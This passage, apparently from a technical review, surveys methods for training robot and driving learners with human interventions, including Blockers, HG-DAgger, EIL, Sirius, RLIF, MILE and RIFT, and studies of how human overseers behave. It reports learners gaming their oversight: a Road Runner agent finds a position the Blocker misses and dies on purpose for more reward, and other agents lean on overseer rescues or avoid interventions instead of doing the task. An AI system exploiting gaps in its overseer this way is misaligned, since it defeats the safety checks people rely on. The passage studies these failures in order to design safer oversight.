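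The human watched for only about four and a half hours. The team then used the human's decisions to train a *Blocker*, a neural network that predicts from the screen and the proposed action whether the human would have blocked it. The Blocker oversaw the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training at full speed. Setting its threshold involved the same tradeoff between misses and false alarms. The team started with a threshold low enough to block far too much, then raised it until the learner could master the game.

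In Pong, the Blocker also worked on learners it had not been trained with, including one that had previously been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

Road Runner was harder because the learner could gain from a catastrophe. If it died at the right moment, it replayed part of Level 1, where it scored more points than on Level 2. An early Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the learner learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker did not recognise this unusual position as dangerous, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight.

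The team then looked through the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker and spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels. The retrained Blocker cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. This twentyfold improvement suggests how much harm a few careless judgements by an overseer can do. The learner still died about once every 10,000 frames.

A learner that maximises reward will find gaps in a fixed overseer if exploiting them increases its reward. This failure is less of a worry in imitation learning, because a policy that only copies an expert has no incentive to find such gaps.

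### The labour needed for harder tasks

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time needed to train a Blocker as

time = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time a person takes over each observation, ρ is the number of observations for every attempted catastrophe, and N is the number of attempted catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which comes to a little over four hours.

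The total was that low only because the untrained learner kept trying to enter the forbidden zone. Once it had learned to stay away, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the team had started with a learner that careful, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 seconds, or about 110 days of continuous watching. They estimate that Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms to explore, would take at least a year, because a learner might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall from.

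This is awkward for learning from interventions, because the learner has usually been trained on demonstrations and starts out fairly competent. The better it drives, the longer the overseer has to watch to get each useful example.

One remedy is to deliberately put the learner in situations where it might cause a catastrophe. In Space Invaders, the learner responded to blocking by staying at the left edge of the screen, where it could not shoot the other barriers. The team estimated that it would take 70 hours to leave, so they started some games with the player in the centre or on the right. Another remedy is to call the human only when the learner approaches a dangerous or unfamiliar region, but the program that decides when to call must then catch every new kind of catastrophe. *UniIntervene++* (2026) goes further and uses a learned program to decide when to intervene and what to do,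 but keeps human takeover as a backstop.

### Taking over once trouble has begun: HG-DAgger

Kelly and colleagues' HG-DAgger, short for human-gated DAgger, is the standard example of takeover. The learner drives until the overseer sees that it has entered an unsafe region. They call the set of states that the overseer considers safe the *permitted set*, P, and write the gate as

g = 1 if the present state is outside P, and 0 otherwise.

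This gate depends on the car's position, whereas Bi and colleagues' rule depends on what the car is about to do. The overseer may also know things that the learner's sensors don't pick up. Otherwise the algorithm follows the usual intervention loop, starting from a cloned policy and retraining after every few runs. Its main addition is a log of how uncertain the learner was at each takeover.

To measure uncertainty, Kelly and colleagues use an *ensemble*, a group of neural networks trained for the same task. The networks tend to agree in familiar states and disagree in unfamiliar ones. The policy sets the steering angle and the speed, so the computer works out how much the networks' answers vary for each, and combines the two variances v₁ and v₂ into a single number called *doubt*:

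doubt = √(v₁² + v₂²).

The algorithm then sets a threshold, τ, equal to the average of the last quarter of the logged doubts. After 40 interventions, for example, it averages the last ten. It uses the late interventions because they come from policies that closely resemble the finished one. Kelly and colleagues used τ after training to predict where the finished policy would be safe. It did not affect who drove in these experiments.

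In the test, the learner had to weave between stationary cars placed about every 30 metres along a two-lane road. Each method started from a policy cloned from 10,000 expert labels and then collected up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or further behaviour cloning, with fewer collisions and fewer departures from the road.

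The finished policy had 0.6 collisions per kilometre when it started in states with doubt below τ, and 7.5 when it started in states with doubt above τ. Doubt clearly separates safer states from more dangerous ones, but even the lower collision rate is far too high for safe driving.

Kelly and colleagues also trained and tested policies on a real car, with the stationary cars simulated in software. The HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times. The reported rates imply that the DAgger and cloned policies each drove only about a kilometre, so a single incident could have changed the ranking, and Kelly and colleagues treat the results only as a reason for further testing. A separate safety driver monitored the real car throughout training and testing,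 so its safety never depended on the intervening expert alone.

### Previewing the next movement

A machine that plans several steps ahead can show its plan to the overseer, who can then take over before a mistake without having to approve every action. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) drew the learner's predicted path on the screen for simulated driving and robot tasks, so that overseers would not constantly have to guess what the learner would do next.

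But early takeovers weaken part of the safety argument, because if the overseer always steps in while the car is still safe, the recordings contain no recoveries from danger. Cai and colleagues compensate by assuming that the overseer would prefer the same correction in the next few states on the predicted path. This assumption gets less reliable the further ahead they apply it.

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested previews on a real robot arm in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*. The operator wore a headset that showed the gripper's planned path for the next 1.5 seconds. Across four tasks, average success was 70.3% with their method and 44.0% with HG-DAgger. But their method also changed the training, teaching the policy to prefer the operator's movement over the rejected plan. When they added only the preview to HG-DAgger, success rose on two tasks, fell on one and stayed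 the same on the fourth. They measured success after training, so the experiment doesn't show how many accidents the preview prevented.

### Does an overseer guarantee safety?

Bi and colleagues write that learning from interventions "guarantees the safety", but the two papers they cite, by Saunders and colleagues and by Waytowich and colleagues (the Cycle-of-Learning paper), don't support such a strong claim. Waytowich and colleagues ran no experiments, and Saunders and colleagues' learner kept dying in Road Runner. Bi and colleagues themselves report how far and how long the car drove between interventions, but not how many times it crashed during training. Their claim is true if the overseer notices every danger in time and always recovers from it, but it is uncertain whether an overseer will do so.

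Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, replace the guarantee with a bound:

V ≤ [ε + κ + γε²K / (1 − γ)] / (1 − γ).

V is the expected number of unsafe steps during a guarded run, and the discount factor γ, which is slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight. ε is the largest chance that the overseer's own action is unsafe at any step. κ is the largest chance that an unsafe action by the learner gets past the overseer, and K measures how wide a range of actions the overseer tolerates. The last line of the proof has ε² where the line before it has ε, so the printed bound looks too low. Either way, the bound is zero only if ε and κ are both zero. If the overseer never acts unsafely, the bound reduces to κ / (1 − γ). With κ = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, that allows an average of 0.1 unsafe steps per run.

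Li and colleagues also counted collisions in a driving simulator, where a person kept their hands on a steering wheel and took over when danger approached. They compared HG-DAgger with IWR, a similar method that gives intervention data extra weight, and with their own method, HACO, which also learns from the stretches when the learner drives.

| Method | Collisions during training | Success when driving alone | Collisions per run when driving alone |
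|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 38 | 4% | 2.38 |
| IWR | 77 | 64% | 3.39 |
| HACO | 30 | 83% | 0.79 |
| Human driver | – | 98% | 0.16 |

During HACO's roughly 50 minutes of training, the car hit something every 100 seconds on average, even with a human supervising it. Supervision came nowhere near guaranteeing safety there, although people may well be less careful in a simulator than in a real car.

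Li and colleagues emphasise that the most competitive unguarded reinforcement learning program had about 2,770 collisions, nearly a hundred times as many as HACO. But that program trained for a million steps and HACO for only 30,000, so the rates were 2.8 and 1.0 collisions per thousand steps. The per-step comparison is somewhat unfair to HACO, because the longer training includes many steps by a nearly finished policy. Still, much of the reduction in collisions came from needing less training, which is a real safety benefit of learning quickly from a human.

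Automated safeguards have similar limits. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) describes a program that estimates the probability of failure for each action and restricts the learner accordingly. Failures still occurred when the permitted level of failure was zero, mainly because the estimates were inaccurate early in training.

### After the overseer leaves

Safe training doesn't guarantee a safe policy. HG-DAgger had about half as many training collisions as IWR, yet its policy almost never reached the destination without the expert. Li and colleagues attribute this to the small share of intervention data, which HG-DAgger weights no more heavily than the rest. They ran HG-DAgger and IWR only once each, so the result is weak evidence of how the two would compare elsewhere.

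The learner can come to rely on the overseer to rescue it. HACO estimates how good each action is from the overseer's choices and trains the policy to choose actions with high estimates. When Li and colleagues removed the penalty for triggering a takeover, the learner drove straight for the edge of the road. Takeovers had raised its estimates because a competent human drove after each one. Without the overseer, it never reached the destination. The full version of HACO avoids this, but its policy drives rather slowly because overseers usually brake to get out of trouble.

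Wagener and colleagues show what a guarantee for the unguarded policy requires. In their method, a program compares each proposed action with what a cautious backup policy would do. If the proposed action is too much riskier, the backup takes over, and the learner's training data treat the run as having ended there with a penalty. The learner therefore has a reason to stay out of such situations by itself. They prove that

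risk of the learned policy alone ≤ risk of the backup policy + e,

where e is how far the learner falls short of the best policy for this modified task. If the backup fails 1% of the time and e is 0.02, the learned policy fails at most 3% of the time. The proof requires a known set of unsafe states, an intervention rule that meets certain formal conditions, and a backup that is reliable from the starting state. A human overseer rarely comes with a known failure rate, so the result doesn't carry over directly.

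Interventions can also reduce the learner's reward, because it can't explore the situations where the program intervenes. If the best policy would enter those situations with probability P, the learner may lose up to 2P / (1 − γ) in total reward, in addition to e. With γ at 0.99 and P at 1%, this additional loss is at most 2 out of a possible 100.

Saunders and colleagues avoided the problem by never removing the Blocker. In Pong, they also tried a learner that was penalised for catastrophes but was free to cause them once the human stopped watching. Its catastrophe rate fell but never reached zero. Once the learner avoided the forbidden zone, it stopped seeing examples of it and gradually forgot to avoid it as training continued. The attempts to enter the zone stopped when the team ended training and made the policy always choose its most probable action. DAgger-style training is less prone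 to this forgetting because the old interventions stay in the data and training normally ends before the policy drives alone.

Kelly and colleagues propose a compromise for that stage. The car would drive itself while its measured doubt stayed low, and a more conservative controller would take over when doubt rose too high. They leave this for future work.

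## What interventions and their absence teach the learner

The simplest approach, used by HG-DAgger, is to copy the overseer's corrections and discard the steps in which the learner was driving. But those steps also contain information. If an overseer watches the car for 40 seconds and then grabs the wheel, the driving was probably acceptable for the first 35 seconds and unacceptable only in the last few.

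### Copying only the corrections

Suppose every correction starts with the car about 80 centimetres right of centre, and each time the overseer steers left. A policy that steers left at 80 centimetres fits these data perfectly, whatever it does at 10 centimetres. It could steer right at 10, drift out to 80, turn back and start again, and still match every correction. It has learned to recover but not to stay near the centre. Demonstrations of ordinary driving help because they show what to do near the centre, which the corrections don't.

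In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) similarly found that a policy they trained with HG-DAgger kept a small robot car away from the walls but made it weave jerkily. They attribute the weaving to training data consisting mostly of abrupt recoveries.

Throwing away the learner's steps may also make the retrained policy behave quite differently from the previous one, as Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*. The new policy then makes new mistakes in places that the old corrections don't cover.

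### Expert Intervention Learning

Spencer and colleagues' method, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), assumes that the overseer leaves the learner alone while it stays within a region of good enough combinations of state and action, even if the overseer would choose differently. As soon as the learner leaves this region, the overseer takes over and brings it back. EIL therefore trains the learner to drive well enough that nobody needs to step in, which is easier than driving exactly like the overseer.

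The learner has a cost function Q(s, a), and its policy picks the action with the lowest cost. (In COACH, Q stood for future reward, so higher was better. Here lower is better.) EIL turns the overseer's behaviour into constraints on this function:

- For a good-enough pair, Q(s, a) ≤ B.
- For a bad pair, Q(s, a) > B.
- For an action the overseer took during an intervention, Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for every other action a′.

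Spencer and colleagues set the fixed threshold B to 0. Its value doesn't matter, because the whole cost function can shift up or down to fit it.

The designer chooses what fraction α_L of the learner's stretch of driving before a takeover to label as bad, counting back from the takeover. The earlier steps in the stretch count as good enough. If the overseer usually takes over in a bad position, the designer can also label the first fraction α_E of the overseer's steps as bad, so one step can have two labels.

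Here is a short invented run, with both fractions set to a quarter. The car can steer left, go straight or steer right.

| Steps | Driver | Distance right of centre | Action | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Learner | 0, 5, 10, 20, 30, 45 cm | Straight | Good enough |
| 7–8 | Learner | 60, 75 cm | Straight | Bad |
| 9 | Overseer | 90 cm | Left | Intervention and bad |
| 10–11 | Overseer | 80, 50 cm | Left | Intervention |
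| 12 | Overseer | 20 cm | Straight | Intervention |

The two labels on step 9 are consistent. Together they require the cost of steering left at 90 centimetres to be above 0, because the car shouldn't have reached that position, but below the cost of the other two actions, because steering left is the best move there.

The "good enough" label is more doubtful for step 6, because the car was already drifting at 45 centimetres and did not correct its course. A larger α_L would fix that label but might also mark acceptable earlier steps as bad. The best setting depends on how far ahead the machine plans and how quickly the overseer reacts. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) uses a similar threshold model for overseers who step in late.

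### The losses

Simply counting broken constraints gives a function that jumps from one value to the next, which is hard to minimise. EIL instead uses *hinge losses*, which are zero while a constraint holds and grow with the size of the violation:

good-enough loss = max(0, Q(s, a) − B)

bad loss = max(0, B − Q(s, a))

intervention loss = the sum, over the other actions a′, of max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)).

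The total is the first two losses plus λ times the third. In the experiments λ was 1.

Suppose the current function gives going straight a cost of −0.4 at step 2 and −0.3 at step 7. Step 2 is good enough and its cost is below 0, so there is no loss. Step 7 is bad and its cost should be above 0, so the loss is 0.3. At step 10, suppose the costs are 0.5 for left, 0.2 for straight and 0.9 for right. The overseer chose left, whose cost is lower than that of right but 0.3 higher than that of straight, so the loss is again 0.3. Training will raise the cost of going straight at 60 centimetres and lower the cost of left relative to straight at 80 centimetres.

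Under these formulas, a function that gives every action a cost of exactly 0 has zero loss, even though it gives the car no reason to prefer one action to another. An implementation needs to rule this out, for example with a margin that requires bad actions to have a cost of at least 1.

### The no-regret guarantee

EIL borrows its guarantee from DAgger, and like DAgger it retrains on all the data so far after each round. As before, ε is the average loss of the best single policy over all N rounds of data. The *regret* γ is the amount by which the policies that actually drove did worse than that on average:

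average loss of the N policies = ε + γ.

At least one policy must do as well as the average, so its loss is at most ε + γ. Each policy's loss comes from the states its own driving led to, so this bound holds for the situations the policy will meet. If the losses are strongly convex, retraining on all the data makes γ shrink roughly in proportion to 1/N.

The guarantee does not limit the size of ε. If no cost function of the chosen form can match the overseer's judgements, the learner will still drive badly. The proof also assumes convex losses, which rules out neural networks, although the same update can train them. Because of the loophole, a low hinge loss doesn't necessarily mean few interventions.

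The total loss is a sum, so Spencer and colleagues can apply the theorem to its parts. The result still holds with only the good-enough and bad losses, so someone with only an emergency-stop button could train the learner. With only the intervention loss, which is how they interpret HG-DAgger, the policy becomes nearly as good as possible at imitating recoveries but may be arbitrarily bad at avoiding situations that require them. With all the losses, the policy does nearly as well as possible on the weighted total.

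### The robot-car experiment

Spencer and colleagues tested EIL on a one-tenth-scale car that had to take a sharp right turn. At each step the car chose among 64 short manoeuvres. The cost function had only five adjustable weights, for crossing a boundary, curvature, distance to the nearest obstacle, distance from the planned path and a constant term. The learning problem was very small, which helps explain why a few hundred samples were enough.

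Every method started from the same very bad weights and one example run, then had 24 rounds of up to 70 steps. EIL treated the last 15 learner steps before a takeover, or about three metres of driving, as bad. The sample counts below show how many samples each method needed to drive consistently without collisions.

| Method | Expert samples | Total samples | Jerkiness of final policy | Average distance to obstacles |
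|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Not achieved in 1,680 | Not achieved in 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.341 m |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.396 m |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.437 m |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.675 m |

HG-DAgger got round the corner with fewer expert samples than EIL and half the total driving, and it kept slightly further from obstacles. EIL drove more smoothly, with jerkiness (how fast the steering angle changes) close to the human's, while HG-DAgger's was nearly twice as high. This supports the idea that the learner's uncorrected driving contains useful information, but it doesn't show that EIL needs less human effort.

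In simulation, EIL did best on both expert samples and total samples. However, the simulated overseer intervened by exactly the rule that EIL assumes, and judged the car with a cost function of the same form as the learner's. Real overseers fit these assumptions less closely. The physical test involved one expert and one corner, and the expert was told to intervene as consistently as possible.

### How strict the overseer should be

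The simulated overseer took over whenever the cost of the learner's action exceeded a threshold. Spencer and colleagues varied this threshold from −1 (very strict) to 1 (very lax) and measured the learner after 200 steps. Learning was slower at both extremes. A strict overseer does most of the driving, so training becomes much like behaviour cloning and the learner rarely gets into enough trouble to learn from it. A lax overseer lets mistakes pass without correcting them or demonstrating what to do.

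This conflicts with the safety rule. An overseer who fears a crash far more than a needless takeover will step in at the slightest danger, which may well be too early for efficient learning. On a public road, safety has to come first. In a simulator, or with a small car at low speed, the overseer can wait longer.

### Weighting the samples: IWR and Sirius

Mandlekar and colleagues keep ordinary behaviour cloning but change how much each sample counts. Their method, intervention-weighted regression (IWR), stores the overseer's steps in one set and the learner's steps in another, and draws equally from both during training. This amounts to minimising

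‖π(s_I) − a_I‖² + ‖π(s_R) − a_R‖²,

where I marks the overseer's samples and R the robot's. With 660 overseer frames and 2,940 learner frames, as in the earlier 15-minute run, each overseer frame counts about 4.5 times as much as a learner frame. The weight depends only on who was in control, not on how close the step was to a takeover.

IWR assumes that people step in at *bottlenecks*, places where only a precise sequence of movements works, such as pushing a pod into a coffee machine. If so, the corrections show where the hard parts are and how to get through them. Training on the learner's own steps as well keeps the new policy close to the old one.

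The team tested this with a simulated robot arm that people controlled remotely by moving a smartphone. On a task of putting a rod through a ring, IWR succeeded 87.3% of the time and HG-DAgger 75.3%. A version that kept all the steps but didn't balance them reached 74.7%, so the extra data helped only when the steps were balanced. On a coffee-machine task with three operators, IWR succeeded 87.5% of the time and HG-DAgger 69.6%. When IWR was trained on the data collected for HG-DAgger, it succeeded 87.3% of the time on the rod task and 85.6% on the coffee-machine task, so most of the improvement came from how IWR used the data.

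IWR has an obvious weakness, which is that it also copies the mistakes that led to the takeover. In the 12-step run, it would train the car to go straight at 60 and 75 centimetres. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, remove these steps. Their system, Sirius, sorts samples into demonstrations, interventions, steps just before an intervention, and other robot steps. The weight of a sample in class c is

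w = P\*(c) / P(c),

where P(c) is the share of the data that belongs to the class and P\*(c) is the share the designer would like it to have. Interventions get a share of one half, demonstrations keep their actual share, and the 15 steps before each takeover get nothing. Fifteen steps took about two seconds, which was their operator's average reaction time. The other robot steps get whatever is left.

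Suppose the data consist of 20% demonstration steps, 10% intervention steps, 5% steps just before an intervention and 65% other robot steps. Each demonstration step then has a weight of 1, each intervention step a weight of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5, and each of the other robot steps a weight of 0.3 / 0.65, or about 0.46.

Sirius gives a bad step zero weight, which leaves it out of training, while EIL uses the step as evidence against the action. Sirius also assumes that the rest of the robot's behavior is worth copying, which is reasonable only if the overseer would have stopped anything worse.

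Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on two simulated and two real assembly and packing tasks. They report success rates 8% higher in simulation and 27% higher on real robots than the best earlier methods. In simulation, giving interventions a share of one half worked best. They suggest that a smaller share made too little use of the interventions and a larger one left too little variety in the data. Treating any of the special classes as ordinary robot steps made the policy worse.

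They also tried limiting the memory to 500 runs, although one task had produced more than 3,000. When they discarded the runs with the fewest interventions first, the policy did at least as well as with all the data, and training converged twice as fast. Successful runs without interventions apparently soon become repetitive. However, each task had only one operator, and they trained each method only once on the real robots.

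### Treating a takeover as a penalty: RLIF

EIL and Sirius both need someone to decide how many steps before a takeover are bad. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, criticise EIL for depending on this setting. Their method compares two actions at each step of an intervention, the one the human took and the one the robot would have taken. Training pushes the value of the first towards 1 and of the second towards −1, and then passes these values back to earlier steps:

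value of a step ≈ γ × value of the best action at the next step.

A step that leads towards trouble gets a low value without anyone labeling it. In a driving simulator with an automated expert, this method completed more routes than EIL and needed fewer interventions. The team also trained two real robots from scratch, one to avoid obstacles and one to follow a person, in 15 minutes.

RLIF, short for reinforcement learning from intervention feedback, relies on the timing alone. Luo and colleagues set

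reward = −1 for the last step before a takeover, and 0 for every other step.

In the 12-step run, step 8 gets a reward of −1. Reinforcement learning then searches for the policy with the highest total reward, which means the fewest takeovers, with later ones counting for less. Going straight at 60 centimetres leads to a takeover nearly every time, so its estimated value falls close to −1. Going straight at the centre of the lane precedes a takeover in this run but not in most others, so its estimated value stays near 0.

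RLIF assumes that the overseer can tell when the learner is doing badly, but not that the overseer's correction is good. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A policy that copied the driver would learn to slam on the brakes. Avoiding the situation would be better, and RLIF's penalty encourages the learner to do that.

For their simulations they modelled the overseer like this:

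probability of intervening = β if Q_ref(s, overseer's action) > Q_ref(s, learner's action) + δ, and 1 − β otherwise.

Q_ref is the overseer's estimate of how well things will go after an action, and β is a number close to 1, such as 0.95. A small δ here means a strict overseer, the opposite of its meaning in Bi and colleagues' work.

This model separates an overseer's skill at the task from its judgement about when to intervene, and most of the useful information was in the timing of the interventions. On a task with a one-legged hopping robot, the weakest overseer scored about 15 when it controlled the robot itself, on a scale where the reference expert scores 100. With this overseer, HG-DAgger reached 25 and RLIF reached 108. When the interventions came at random moments, RLIF's score fell to 75 and varied widely between runs. On a task where a robot hand had to rotate a pen, the averages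 over strong and weak overseers were 78 for RLIF, 54 for HG-DAgger and 35 for RLIF with random timing.

However, these weak overseers were much better at judging when to take over than at doing the task. When Luo and colleagues made that judgement worse, the learned policies got worse too.

Their theory points the same way. Let V\* be the total reward of the best possible policy, V_exp that of the overseer's own driving, and V_ref that of a policy that acts on the overseer's judgement. Under their assumptions,

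RLIF's shortfall ≤ min(V\* − V_ref, V\* − V_exp) + δε / (1 − γ).

Here ε is how often the learned policy disagrees with these reference policies. The DAgger bound is similar but has V\* − V_exp in place of the minimum. If V\* is 100, V_ref is 95 and V_exp is 60, that term is 5 for RLIF and 40 for DAgger.

With a human overseeing a real robot arm, RLIF learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. It succeeded every time after six rounds, or about 20 minutes. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with 95% success after seven rounds. This suggests that the timing of an attentive person's interventions can be informative enough to learn from in practice, at least on short tasks.

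### Modelling the decision to intervene: MILE

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model the overseer's decision in more detail. An overseer usually has to decide before seeing the robot's next action, and therefore relies on a *mental model*, an expectation of what the robot will do. Taking over also requires effort. If the overseer would choose action a, their model is

probability of intervening = Φ(Q(s, a) − Q̄(s) − c),

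where Q is the value of an action (higher is better again), Q̄ is the average value of what the overseer expects the robot to do, and c is the effort of taking over. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that converts any number to a probability.

Suppose the overseer's action is worth 2 and c is 1. If the overseer expects the robot's action to be worth 0.5, the probability of intervening is Φ(0.5), or 69%. If the overseer expects it to be worth 1.8, the probability is Φ(−0.8), or 21%.

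The computer knows none of these values, but it can avoid needing them. Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that the human chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q). The difference in value between two actions is then the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities, so the formula can use a policy in place of Q. The program trains two neural networks together, one for the policy and one for the mental model, and minimises

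λ × (error in predicting when the human intervenes) + (1 − λ) × (error in predicting what the human does),

with λ at one half.

MILE also learns when the overseer does not intervene. If the networks predict a 69% chance of an intervention and none happens, the first error is −ln(0.31), or about 1.17, compared with about 0.24 if they had predicted 21%. Training therefore adjusts the policy and the mental model so that together they predict a lower chance of intervention in that situation.

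In four simulated tasks with only 15 runs of data, MILE beat or tied HG-DAgger, IWR, Sirius and RLIF. On two tasks with repeated rounds, it took at most ten rounds to match the expert who had supervised it, and then did better. But the simulated overseers followed MILE's formula, which gave it an advantage. The other methods also had no demonstrations, which they normally start with. When the team added a few demonstrations on one task, the imitation methods became competitive, although they levelled off at around the expert's success rate.

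The tests with people are more convincing. In one, a person supervised a real robot arm as MILE learned to put a block through a matching hole in a box. After four rounds of three runs each, MILE succeeded 80% of the time, while the other imitation methods hardly improved. In a separate study, ten people supervised the same task and intervened about 30% to 40% of the time. MILE predicted their interventions better than a neural network trained only to classify them, and better than always guessing that nobody would step in.

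The model uses only the current state, although Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that people may wait to see whether the robot can recover. The model also assumes that the overseer has an accurate idea of how the robot behaves, which is unlikely in the first few minutes.

### When avoiding interventions isn't enough: RIFT

Methods that only penalise takeovers can teach a policy to avoid interventions without doing its task, like a car that never leaves its parking space. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) shows this in an experiment with a simulated lunar lander, where an overseer intervened if the lander came down too fast near the ground. RLIF, one such method, learned to avoid interventions by staying away from the ground, so it didn't land.

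A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state. All the possible descriptions form a *polytope*, a solid with flat sides. The intervention rate is a linear function of these frequencies, so the policies with the fewest interventions all lie on one face of the polytope. If the overseer rejects every action that differs from the expert's, that face shrinks to a single point, the expert's policy. If the overseer rejects only one disastrous action, the face is large and includes many useless policies.

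Pronovost and colleagues call an intervention strategy *informative* if all the policies on this face do about equally well at the real task. RLIF depends on an informative strategy because, once there are no interventions left to avoid, only the reinforcement learning algorithm's built-in preference for random actions determines which of these policies it learns.

A stricter overseer is more informative for a learner that relies only on the timing of interventions, and in these experiments RLIF did well with strict overseers and worse with lax ones. Spencer and colleagues, by contrast, found that excessive strictness slowed learning, but they counted the overseer's driving as a burden, and their learner also needed data from its own mistakes. Pronovost and colleagues' simulated overseer only pressed a stop button, so greater strictness required no extra driving.

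Their remedy is RIFT, short for residual intervention fine-tuning. It starts from an existing policy π₀, usually one cloned from demonstrations, and penalises the learner for moving away from it. RIFT maximises the expected value of

Σ γ^t × [−φ(s_t, a_t) − ω × KL(π(s_t) ‖ π₀(s_t))].

φ is the probability that the overseer intervenes. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the new policy's action probabilities differ from the old ones, and ω sets the importance of that difference. In the lander experiments ω was 0.001, so avoiding interventions came first.

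As ω approaches zero, RIFT chooses among the policies that cause no interventions as if each action earned a reward of log π₀(a | s), still with some preference for randomness. Suppose the starting policy would continue a gentle descent with probability 0.3 and climb away with probability 0.01. The rewards are about −1.2 and −4.6, so RIFT favours the descent. Pronovost and colleagues also prove that the best policy under this objective never causes more interventions than the starting policy. The best policy under RLIF's objective can cause more if the preference for randomness is too strong.

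In the lander tests, RIFT succeeded 99% of the time and RLIF 62%. When the overseer missed 99% of the steps that should have triggered a stop, RIFT still succeeded 95% of the time, but RLIF fell to 20%. False alarms hurt RIFT more than missed interventions did. When they stopped about 99% of good runs, both methods succeeded around 60% of the time. A false alarm does more damage because it ends the run, so the learner never sees what would have followed, while a missed intervention only weakens the penalty.

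RIFT can also go beyond its starting policy. In one test, the overseer's rule rejected even the expert's approach to the ground. RIFT learned to come down more slowly than either the expert or the starting policy, and sometimes circled back for a second attempt.

These were hard conditions for RLIF because, with only a stop button, the learner got no examples from the overseer of how to do the task. Luo and colleagues had provided some by letting the overseer take control for a few steps after stopping the robot and including those steps in the data.

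RIFT depends on the starting policy containing some knowledge of the task. Pronovost and colleagues tested this with a starting policy that had learned only to avoid interventions. It succeeded nearly half the time, and RIFT left that rate almost unchanged. The researchers also prove that no method of choosing among the policies with the fewest interventions is right for every task, so the missing information about the task has to come from another source, such as demonstrations.

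No human has yet supervised RIFT. Each training run lasted 2.5 million steps, so at four steps a second, a person would have to watch continuously for about a week.

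## How people behave as overseers

Human time is expensive, so researchers usually develop these methods with simulated overseers. In RLIF and MILE, these overseers decide when to take over by judging only the robot's next action. A method developed this way may work less well with real people if they take over for other reasons or correct the robot badly.

### What makes people take over

*Q-OIL*, from November 2026, studied eight people who were familiar with controlling robots remotely. Each supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks that involved picking up, placing or assembling objects. They watched from two camera angles and took over with a 3D mouse. The team recorded about 200,000 steps over 24 training runs, and a person was in control for about 40,000 of them.

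To judge how well the robot was doing at each step, the team trained a strong reference policy for each task and used it to estimate V\*(s), the value of each state. The robot earned a reward only for finishing the task, so a state's value depends on how many steps remain. With a discount factor of 0.99, a state 35 steps from success is worth 0.99³⁵, or about 0.70, and a state 69 steps away is worth about 0.50.

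When people took over, the gap in value between the robot's chosen action and the best one available was no larger than at other times. But the value of the state had levelled off or dropped over the preceding steps, so people were apparently reacting to a lack of progress rather than to a single bad action. The comparison is slightly biased against the single-action explanation, because wasting one step lowers the value by only about 1%, which is hard to detect.

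The team turned this into a model of when people intervene:

probability of intervening = α if V\*(s_t) − V\*(s_{t−k}) < δ, and β otherwise.

The difference is the progress over the last k steps, and δ is the least progress the overseer will accept. The best fit to the human data had k = 9 and δ = −0.158, with α at about 0.6. A fall in value from 0.70 to 0.50 within nine steps would therefore trigger the rule. Such a fall means the robot went from 35 steps away from success to 69, perhaps because it dropped something. A robot that stands still loses no value and doesn't trigger the rule, so the fitted rule describes setbacks better than it describes stalling.

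The team compared the model with two alternatives on human data they had not used for fitting.

| Basis for predicting an intervention | Predicted interventions that happened | Actual interventions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Recent progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| Quality of the present action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Chance, at the human rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |

Recent progress is the best of the three predictors but still a poor one, because more than four in five of the interventions it predicted never happened.

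The progress model did much better at predicting which learning algorithms would work with people. Four people supervised six algorithms on two tasks, and the team ranked the algorithms by final success rate. The progress model put all six in the same order, a rank correlation of 1.0. A random ordering would have a 1 in 720 chance of matching. The model based on single actions was too favourable to HG-DAgger, so a researcher who relied on it could have chosen the wrong algorithm. However, the human ranking could easily change with four different people.

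There are two bigger reasons for caution. The study's participants were asked to intervene when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress, so the main finding partly reflects those instructions. The tasks also posed little physical danger, so the finding may not carry over to driving. A car heading for a barrier at a steady speed keeps making progress until it crashes, and an overseer who waited for progress to stall would intervene too late.

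### How good the corrections were

The team scored each human action by comparing how far it left the robot from success with how far the best action would have left it:

score = steps to success after the action / steps to success after the best action.

On a scale where a perfect action scores 1 and worse actions score higher, demonstrations averaged 1.91 and interventions 3.16. If the best action would leave the robot 20 steps from success, an average demonstration action would leave it about 38 steps away and an average intervention action about 63. In 30% of the intervention stretches, the robot ended up further from success than when the person took over.

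These scores depend on the reference policy's estimates, which may underrate actions it rarely tried. The gap between interventions and demonstrations is still large, which is a problem for methods such as HG-DAgger that treat every correction as an example to copy.

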